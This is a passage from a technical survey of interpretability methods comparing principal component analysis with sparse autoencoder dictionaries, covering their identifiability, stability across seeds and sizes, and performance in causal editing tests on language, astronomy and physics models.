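Now take two networks that produce exactly these states but use them differently. The first outputs h₁, which is 0.87 times the sum z₁ + z₂. The second outputs z₁ alone. A step of length 1 in each direction has these effects:

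| Direction of the step | Output reads the sum | Output reads only the first feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First component | 1 | 0.58 |
| Second component | 0 | 1 |
| First feature | 0.87 | 1 |
| Second feature | 0.87 | 0 |

In the first network, no direction has a larger effect on the output than the first component, although that component is neither of the two features. In the second network, a step along the second component changes the output as much as a step along the first feature, even though that component accounts for only a quarter of the variance. PCA produces the same result for both networks because it doesn't use their outputs.

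If the features are at an angle θ instead of 60 degrees, the two variances are 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. At 90 degrees the variances are equal, and PCA can't distinguish the features from any other perpendicular pair. When the variances are nearly equal, the axes are unique but hard to estimate. At 87 degrees the variances are 1.05 and 0.95, and with 1,000 normally distributed states, sampling error typically rotates the axes by about 18 degrees. At 60 degrees, the typical error is less than 2 degrees. PCA therefore recovers independent features only when their directions are perpendicular and their variances differ clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that PCA has too few directions for a layer with more features than dimensions.

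PCA's result also depends on the coordinates. If the toy agent's three entries are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, all three components have equal variance, so PCA does not determine their axes. The second version of the agent behaves identically but stores h1 + h2 and 0.1 × h2 in place of h1 and h2. In the same situations, its component variances are 2.005, 1 and 0.005, so PCA does determine the axes.

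### Artefacts in smooth trajectories

Each of an agent's hidden states usually resembles the one before, and this smoothness alone can produce an orderly pattern in PCA. *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of a random walk in a space with very many dimensions. Each position is the previous one plus a random step, so the walk has no preferred direction, yet the first component holds about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Over time, the position along the first component follows half a cosine wave and the position along the second follows a full one, so plotting one against the other gives an arc.

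One episode of the Sokoban agent might give a hundred states of 19,200 numbers each. Applying PCA to them could produce a simple curved path in two dimensions even if the state had only drifted.

Shinn (2023) calls such patterns phantom oscillations in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*. They can arise from smoothness in the data, or from one pattern that occurs at slightly different times in different recordings. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't expose them, because equally smooth new data produce the same waves. A better control is to run PCA on artificial trajectories that are as smooth as the real ones but have no other structure.

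### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If z₁ and z₂ in the 60-degree example are normally distributed, two perpendicular features with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 would produce states with the same distribution. No method that uses only the states could determine which pair produced them.

Sparsity can make the two features identifiable. Suppose each feature is absent from 90% of states and has an activation of 10/3 in the others, which keeps its variance at 1. Then 81% of states contain neither feature, 18% contain exactly one and 1% contain both. The states with one feature lie on two lines 60 degrees apart. PCA still returns the sum and the difference of their directions because the covariance matrix is unchanged, but a dictionary with two entries can recover the features.

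*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) gives general conditions under which the states determine the dictionary. Suppose every state is an exact weighted sum of at most k entries from a dictionary with m entries, no two different such sums give the same state, and the recorded states cover the combinations of entries well enough. Then any dictionary with m entries that rebuilds every state from at most k of its entries is the original one, apart from the order and scale of the entries. When k = 2, for example, states that combine entries 1 and 2 fill a plane, states that combine entries 1 and 3 fill another, and the two planes meet only along the direction of entry 1.

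Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that a language model's representations are exact sparse sums of well-separated directions and that the inputs cover every combination. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe the representations exactly with fewer entries per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. They call the directions in the original dictionary atomic features.

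### How trained dictionaries can miss the unique answer

The theorems require varied data. If two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Real data also can't contain every combination of entries, because a dictionary with 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations.

One-sided dependence is enough to make a direction ambiguous. Suppose the feature "dog", with direction d, never appears without the feature "animal", with direction a. For any λ ≥ 0, a state that contains both can be written in two ways:

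z₁a + z₂d = (z₁ + λz₂)a + z₂(d − λa)

Both versions have the same entries active in the same states, so Peng and colleagues treat them as equivalent. But the versions have different directions for "dog", so steering along d and along d − λa has different effects if the output is sensitive to a.

A researcher also has to choose the dictionary's size and sparsity, usually without knowing how many features there are. In the sparse 60-degree example, a third entry along a + b would reconstruct the states that contain both features with one activation of 5.8 instead of two that add up to 6.7. That lowers the standard sparsity penalty without reducing accuracy, so training would favor this entry if the dictionary had room for it. The entry combines the two features and points along the first principal component.

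Training may also fail to find the best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that an SAE's loss function is non-convex. It has many local optima, and gradient descent can settle in different ones depending on where it starts.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights, and matched the latents of two runs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other run, with cosines of at least 0.7. Only 30% were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in a dictionary a quarter of that size for the smaller model Pythia-160M. Across nine seeds, about 35% of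 the latents in one Pythia dictionary had no match in any of the others. Some of these had clear and accurate descriptions, so a latent that is easy to describe may still depend on the seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training data but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

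Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents also referred more often to surface details such as fragments of words.

They then asked whether the unstable latents of different runs at least span the same region of the state. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable directions captured another run's almost as well as a subspace fitted to that second run. They infer that the dictionaries often choose different axes within a shared region. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter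 of the time. This is similar to a tie in PCA, where PCA determines a plane but not the axes in it.

In GPT-2 the shared region is large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture roughly 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so some agreement between runs would be expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that the artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

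The same procedure produced few stable latents on a GPT-2 with random weights, yet automatically generated descriptions of latents could still get high scores. A high-scoring description alone is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the states less accurately than those that keep the k largest activations. Paulo and Belrose also found the standard kind more stable. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another study came to the opposite conclusion, possibly in part because the dictionaries had different numbers of latents that never activate.

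### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations for each state, apart from the order and signs of the entries. They regard this as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree can't both have found the one true set of features. The definition doesn't require the features to be the network's own.

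A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, so the activations need a separate condition. If a dictionary has entries along a, b and their sum, a state that contains both features has two exact descriptions, and two encoders could choose different ones. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries.

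They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and activations if they reconstruct the states well, the entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and entries that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions. Their remedy has three parts, which they add one at a time:

| Version | Artificial data: similarity of dictionaries | Artificial data: overlap of active entries | Pythia-160M: similarity of dictionaries | Pythia-160M: overlap of active entries |
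| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with the k largest activations | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Allow negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalise similar directions that are active together | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also compute activations in several steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full remedy works almost perfectly on artificial data. Some gain over the standard version was likely from the start, because the artificial features had negative activations, which the standard version can't represent. On Pythia, the full remedy gave the most accurate reconstruction but was slightly less stable than the standard version. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Pythia's states may also not meet the conditions of the theorem. The full remedy's reconstruction error was still 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the artificial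 data.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) remove the encoder. For each state, their method solves an optimisation problem to find the best sparse activations, then uses them to improve the dictionary. They tested it on 16 kinds of artificial data. SAEs recovered the true directions well when the dictionary was small and its entries were about equally common, but did much worse when the dictionary was large and a few entries were far more common than the rest. The new method recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 cases.

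Across the artificial tests, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. This supports using agreement as a sign of recovery when the truth is unknown, although Choi and colleagues say it isn't proof. High agreement can also be misleading. One version of their method reached 0.85 agreement on the image model CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates. After they added a penalty for similar directions, only one duplicate remained and agreement fell to 0.78.

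On two language models and two vision models, the final method averaged 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the average SAE. It also divided concepts more finely. A standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while the new method had separate entries for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The two methods may therefore each be self-consistent but divide concepts into different units.

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. Archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points, seemed very stable. But Brzozowski and Chung found that every run had started from the same dictionary. When they gave each run its own random start, the average distance between dictionaries after 50 million tokens was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. They distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilization,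 where runs that start with different dictionaries become more similar.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary might change when a researcher makes it larger. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (made of features that can't be divided further). They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones and measured how well the smaller SAEs reconstructed their inputs. Some latents improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Others duplicated information the smaller SAEs already had and could replace some of their latents.

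Some of the replacements resembled several smaller latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might use six entries, one per colour and one per shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine entries, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large dictionary. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries don't approach a final list of atomic units.

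Peng and colleagues make the opposite prediction. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will still recover the most common ones, if it allows the right number of active entries and the features occur in varied enough combinations. The guarantee is weak, because if feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. To test predictions based on this result, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries of equal size trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched.

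The share of PCA directions that matched across collections was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This fits the theory, in which PCA's directions depend on how common each feature is in the data. However, the comparison somewhat understates PCA's consistency, because components with nearly equal variances can rotate freely while still spanning the same subspace.

In the theory, a broad feature may seem to vanish as a dictionary grows and then return. Peng and colleagues found this with a feature for words beginning with "a". In the smallest dictionary, the latent for "a" was active for 96% of test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it was active for only 24% of them, and separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active in its place for many words. With 131,072 latents, it was active for 95% of the "ab" words, alongside separate latents for the longer prefixes. The dip disappeared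 when they allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so it seems to come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents.

Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries tended to describe the same information with fewer active entries, which favours compounds, whereas Peng and colleagues let most of their larger dictionaries use more entries at a time. This difference may explain part of their disagreement.

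Leask and colleagues broke large-dictionary latents into simpler parts that resembled small-dictionary latents. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, writing small-dictionary latents as mixtures of large-dictionary ones. Neither decomposition alone shows which set of latents is more basic. Similarly, in the 60-degree example, the features and the principal components can each be written as mixtures of the other.

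### What the match rates measure

Match rates can depend on the amount of training data, so a high rate in one study does not necessarily conflict with a low rate in another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of training data. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions have stabilized.

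| Study | What differed between dictionaries | What had to match | Share that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Encoder and decoder directions | 30% (Llama 3 8B), 42% (Pythia-160M) |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | Decoder directions, in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data | Encoder and decoder directions | 2% to 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Size | Decoder directions, in all five larger dictionaries | 69% to 73% |
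| Peng and colleagues | Source of the data | Decoder directions | 26% to 59% |

The models, dictionary sizes and training methods also differ, so we can't use these numbers to rank the causes of instability. Peng and colleagues did not test agreement between seeds, and they leave open whether their results hold for a language model's internal states.

A more basic problem is that the usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, can match a compound direction to one of its parts. That threshold allows an angle of about 46 degrees. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so a "blue square" direction could count as a match for "blue". In the 60-degree example, the first principal component has a cosine of 0.87 with both features. With one-to-one matching, a compound can still match one of its parts, though not both. Peng and colleagues partly address this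 by also comparing when latents are active. On that measure, 60% and 66% of latents persisted in the two models.

### Single neurons as a basis

Another option is to study individual neurons instead of learning a dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the neurons in the feedforward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one kind of function, or one that was far more important than the others. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

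Cammarata offers a broader working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It questions the main explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, which is that networks store more features than they have neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for this explanation, which came from the image model InceptionV1. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixtures of unrelated ones.

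Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations to include and on what counts as one thing. Allowing "small related offshoots" makes a single job easier to find.

Neurons have an advantage over PCA and dictionaries because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The architecture therefore picks out the neuron axes, and no seed or sparsity setting can change them. Fixed axes aren't always meaningful, so the evidence for neurons has to come from the ablations and descriptions. The ablation result shows that the model depends mainly on strong activations. The descriptions were tested on distinguishing a neuron's passages from random text, which is fairly easy. They need a more demanding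 comparison, because Gerasimov and colleagues got good descriptions even for latents of a random network.

The findings about neurons are compatible with the instability of dictionaries. The neurons are inside feedforward layers, while many dictionaries describe the residual stream, whose entries lack the neurons' special status. A recurrent agent may be somewhere in between, depending on its update rule. In the Sokoban agent, for example, the path channels were informative native units. The disagreement is over whether dictionaries are necessary. Tigges and colleagues think researchers can study the network directly instead of through "a learned proxy". But if a network stores more features than it has neurons, some features will have no neuron of their own.

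### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even with better training, PCA and standard SAEs only describe a network's activations. Some researchers argue that the features of the activations can differ from the features of the model, meaning the quantities the network uses in its computations.

Activations may contain structure that the network ignores, such as a cue that raises the toy agent's h1 and lowers its h2 by the same amount. If the cue is an occasional red door and the state varies little otherwise, PCA will rank (1, −1, 0)/√2 first, and a dictionary will probably have a latent for the red door. Even if that latent reappeared with every seed, in larger dictionaries and in new data, and "red door" described it perfectly, it would never affect the agent's turns.

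The activations also may not reveal how the network divides the information it uses. The two networks in the 60-degree example produce identical states, but one uses the sum of the features and the other uses only the first. A method given only the states must return the same directions for both. Likewise, in Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, later layers may read colour and shape separately or respond to blue squares as a unit, and the network does not necessarily use the sparser description.

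There may be no single correct set of directions. An agent could use its memory of its location both to plan routes from rows and columns and to recall which room held a reward. A dictionary of rooms would make the recall computation look simple and the route planning look like hundreds of small connections, while a dictionary of rows and columns would do the reverse.

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that a researcher can first find a readable set of directions and then measure which of them affect the output. That would expose the red-door latent. They also argue that it is useful to know that a network represents "red" and "square" even if it stores them as a compound. Both points are reasonable, but measuring effects afterwards doesn't fully settle how to divide the information. The first principal component, both features and every mixture in between all affect the output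 of the network that reads the sum. Choosing between them requires evidence about the later computation, from the network's weights, its gradients or edits to its state.

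## PCA and dictionaries under the same causal test

Researchers can compare principal components and dictionary latents by editing the same network along both. Several groups have done this since 2023 in language models, an astronomy model and small physics networks, but not in recurrent agents. Principal components did better in some experiments and dictionaries in others, partly because the experiments measured success differently.

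### Few edits or accurate edits

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied Pythia-410M, a GPT-style language model, on the same kind of name task that Makelov and colleagues used. They paired each sentence with a second one that had a different right answer. They then edited the first run at layer 11 to make its predictions match those for the second sentence:

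x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Here x is the state in the first run, cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are latent j's activations in the first and second runs, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers the latents chosen for editing, and the edit applies at every token position. The researchers used a search algorithm on 50 sentence pairs to choose the order of edits, running it separately for each kind of direction.

Sparse dictionaries required fewer and smaller edits than PCA to bring the predictions equally close to the target. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The experiment had no random-direction control.

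However, the sparser a dictionary was, the further from the target its predictions stopped. Let e and ē be the parts of the two states that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and let x̄ be the state in the second run. Editing every latent then leaves

x′ − x̄ = e − ē

A full set of 1,024 principal components leaves no such remainder, so editing all of them would reproduce the second run exactly.

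*MIB* scores accuracy and does not penalize many edits. Each test has a target variable that the model should use, such as whether to carry a one in the addition task. Copying this variable from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the targets are the answer letter and the position of the right answer.

The researchers trained a mask to select which components to copy, using plain coordinates, principal components or latents from published dictionaries. They also tested DAS, which learns new directions for each target. The table gives the percentage of edited runs with the expected answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

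| Method | ARC letter, Gemma-2-2B | ARC position, Gemma-2-2B | ARC letter, Llama-3.1-8B | ARC position, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Plain coordinates | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| PCA | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
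| Dictionary | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

PCA averaged 8 to 17 points higher than the dictionaries on the science questions and about the same on the carry. But plain coordinates did about as well as PCA on the science questions and 10 points better on Llama's carry, so PCA's lead over the dictionaries is weak evidence that the model computes with principal components.

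### Fifteen dictionaries and one target

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared PCA with many dictionaries instead of one. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images, spectra and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a mask that marks which pixels belong to a detected object. Moving this mask by 25 pixels typically lowered the model's brightness estimate by 79%, although the image was unchanged.

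Kendiukhov tried to restore the brightness estimate by adding one vector to the model's 768-dimensional internal state at the sixth of its twelve encoder blocks. The simplest candidate was the difference in means, which is the average state with the correct mask minus the average state with the displaced one. For each dictionary, Kendiukhov built a vector from the latents whose activations differed most between correct and displaced masks. All candidates had the same length, and Kendiukhov fixed the steering strength for the main comparison in advance. A recovery of 100% means the estimate returned to its value with the correct mask.

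On 192 held-out objects, the difference in means recovered 64.3% and a random vector 13.4%. The other results depended on the dictionary's size, on how many latents or components the method could use at a time, and on the training seed:

| Method | 16 at a time | 32 at a time | 64 at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary of 2,048 | 38.7% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% (three seeds) | 63.0% |
| Dictionary of 8,192 | 37.4% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% (three seeds) | 53.5% |
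| Dictionary of 32,768 | 74.7% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% (three seeds) | 36.4% |
| PCA | 68.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% |

Every dictionary did better than the random vector, but only two did better than the difference in means, and only one did better than PCA with the same number of components. A researcher who had trained only that one dictionary could have reported that dictionaries do better than PCA.

Changing the seed moved recovery by up to 18 points, more than the 12-point gap between the median dictionary and the difference in means. Some of this variation may come from the hardware, because training was not exactly repeatable even with the same seed. Kendiukhov concludes that a single-seed causal test of a dictionary is uninformative. That is fair for the comparison with PCA but too strong for the comparison with random vectors, because every dictionary beat them. Dictionary size may also matter,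 since all three dictionaries of size 8,192 did worse than every dictionary of the other two sizes.

The test may also understate what the dictionaries could do. Kendiukhov chose latents by the gap in their activations, but Guo and colleagues found that activation statistics poorly predict the effect of an edit. Choosing latents by their measured effects might have produced better vectors from the same dictionaries.

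### Removing components from a network

Dictionaries had an advantage in an experiment that measured where an edit's effects occurred. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. Each network has five hidden layers of 128 units, takes a position and a time, and outputs the solution at that point. They trained dictionaries of 512 latents and removed one latent's contribution at a time, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They made the same edit with principal components, with components from independent component analysis (ICA), and with a sparse dictionary that allowed negative activations.

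The smallest share of points that accounted for 80% of the total change in the solution was 18% for dictionary latents, 50% for PCA, 36% for ICA and 38% for the dictionary with negative activations. These figures are for the last hidden layer, averaged over six equations.

This result follows largely from sparsity. The network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so removing a latent changes the solution at each point in proportion to the latent's activation there. A latent that is active at few points can only have a local effect. The fourth layer is an independent test because the edit passes through another nonlinear layer before reaching the output. The share there was 15% for latents and 39% for principal components. But it was 14% for control latents that changed the output by the same overall amount and were not aligned with the physical quantity. Concentrated effects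 are therefore a property of the sparse code and don't distinguish the latents that match a physical quantity.

A more specific test measured where the change occurred. For each physical quantity, such as the gradient at a shock wave, the researchers marked the 20% of points where the quantity was largest. When they removed the latent that best matched the quantity, 48% to 49% of the change fell in that region, depending on the layer. The figure was 27% to 32% for the best-matching principal component and 21% to 26% for the control latents, compared with 20% for an evenly spread effect. This is better evidence for the latents than the size of their overall effect, because the controls came from the same dictionary and had equally large effects overall.

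Dhor and Chen compared PCA directions with dynamical modes, the directions that correspond to their layer-to-layer eigenvalues. Dynamical modes are not dictionary latents. The researchers used 4,096 prompts for the name task in GPT-2 small, where the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.23. Removing eight principal directions at layer 9 eliminated 60% of this difference, while removing eight modes eliminated 25%. With 32 directions, the figures were 67% and 41%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%.

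Removing the eight leading principal components probably changed the state more than removing the eight random directions used as a control. The leading components capture the most variance of any eight directions, while eight random directions out of 768 capture about 1% on average. PCA's advantage may therefore partly reflect larger edits.

Dhor and Chen also found that PCA's advantage faded with depth in a test of prediction rather than ablation. They used a few directions at one layer to predict the whole state at a later one. On a scale where the best possible set of directions scores 0 and a random set scores 1, the gap between PCA and the modes shrank from 0.48 for the next layer to 0.12 for nine layers ahead, but the modes never overtook PCA. When Dhor and Chen also removed the directions at every later layer, PCA still had the larger effect at the layer they analysed.

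### Dictionaries with random parts

If a good score on a causal test requires learned directions, dictionaries with random directions should do badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by restricting parts of a dictionary during training. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder trained normally. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A third version fixed the encoder's random directions and trained the rest.

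The causal test, RAVEL, edits facts. For example, the model processes a sentence about Paris, and a trained mask chooses which latents to copy from a run about Tokyo. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving others alone. These are the results for one type of dictionary, with 73,728 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

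| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions within cosine 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Directions within cosine 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The headline scores of 0.73 and 0.72 are for the fully trained dictionary and the version with a cosine limit of 0.8. The version with fully random directions scored 0.55, only slightly better than making no edit. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first part of the test and pass the second. At layer 19, the trained dictionary and the three main restricted versions all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so that layer is almost useless for comparing them.

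A cosine limit of 0.8 also lets the directions change a lot during training. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with u. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional state typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the restricted directions are extremely unlikely to come within a cosine of 0.8 of any given true feature. But a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for an edit, particularly when the mask can combine many latents. The version with a limit of 0.95 is more surprising, because it scored 0.68 even though its directions can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a given perpendicular direction.

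The difference between 0.73 and 0.72 is far smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, which was 0.04 to 0.05. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.001 across five evaluations of one fixed dictionary at the same layer. This suggests that most of the variation in Korznikov and colleagues' scores comes from training new dictionaries. Across all their layers, models and restricted versions, the fully trained dictionaries had significantly higher editing scores in 20 of 30 comparisons. The other ten are weak evidence that the scores are equal, because each version had only three seeds.

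Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. The results support that criticism, because directions that training could change only slightly can still get a good editing score.

### Why the better method changes

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect which method does better:

| Study | What the edit should change | Directions per edit | Size of the edit | Better method |
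| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All next-token predictions | One, then more | Measured but not fixed | Dictionary, for partial changes |
| *MIB* | One variable | As many as the mask selects | Not fixed | PCA on science questions, neither on the carry |
| Kendiukhov | Brightness estimate | One combined vector | Equal lengths | PCA, against 14 of 15 dictionaries |
| Patil and colleagues | Solution near a physical feature | One | Set by the component removed | Dictionary |
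| Dhor and Chen | Preference for the right name | Up to 32 | Set by the components removed | PCA, against dynamical modes |

Sparse latents suit a local target because they are active on few inputs. The astronomy experiment had a more general target, since moving the mask affected a wide range of objects. Its training data also contained both states with correct masks and states with displaced masks, so the difference between them contributed to the variance that PCA measures. This may have helped PCA find a useful direction.

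The number of edits depends on which inputs the researcher compares. In the earlier 60-degree example, turning on the first feature changes the state by (0.87, 0.5), which takes one dictionary edit or two PCA edits. Turning on both features changes it by (1.73, 0), which takes two dictionary edits or one PCA edit. If features are sparse and independent, changes in a single feature are more common than changes in both, so the dictionary usually needs fewer edits.

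Large edits can also hide differences between methods. In another of Kendiukhov's experiments, the difference in means recovered 46% of the lost brightness and a random vector recovered 5%. At twice the strength, they recovered 89% and 66%, so most of the recovery no longer depended on choosing the right direction.

Reconstruction error matters more when a test replaces the state than when it adds a direction to it. Korznikov and colleagues decode the edited latents to make the new state, so anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct may be lost. One version with a random encoder explained only 11% of the variance and scored 0.40, below the 0.5 expected for no edit. Steering leaves the rest of the state in place, so a dictionary can steer well even if it reconstructs poorly. Kendiukhov's dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error recovered 53.5% of the lost brightness. The dictionary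 that recovered the most, 74.7%, had about three times as much reconstruction error, and only 10.5% of its latents were ever active.

The training seed can change the ranking even among similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one type of dictionary from three seeds each. On the part of RAVEL that measures whether the intended fact changed, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

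The rule for selecting latents can matter as much. Dhor and Chen measured how well 32 components at one layer predict the same components at the next, without making edits. When they selected the most frequently active latents, the error was about 2.05 times that of a baseline built partly from principal directions. With the same dictionaries, the error fell to 0.70 times the baseline's when they selected the latents with the most variable activations.

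### Does a larger effect mean a truer feature?

The difference in means is the average change that the correct mask makes to the astronomy model's state. PCA vectors of the same length restored more of the brightness than the difference in means did. This result has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for whether PCA found a truer feature.

Suppose an input changes a two-number state along (1, 1), and the output equals the first entry. A step of length 1 along the average change, (1, 1), raises the output by 0.71, while a step of the same length along (1, 0) raises it by 1. The stronger direction is also more accurate here, because it leaves out the change in the second entry, which doesn't affect the output.

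But a stronger direction's extra effect can also come from an entry that the input never changed, as with the halfway direction in Tanyel and Ayvaz's example. The recovery score can't distinguish these cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state check would provide a reference for the size of the effect, but telling the cases apart also requires checking which parts of the state the input normally changes.

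Two of the benchmarks that Chanin examined provide more direct evidence that directions with strong causal effects are not necessarily true features. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers remove latents linked to an irrelevant attribute and measure how much less a biased classifier relies on that attribute. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing latents for one class damages that class's classifier more than the others. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained. On artificial data with known features, dictionaries that had recovered those features better tended to get lower SCR scores when the test removed many latents.

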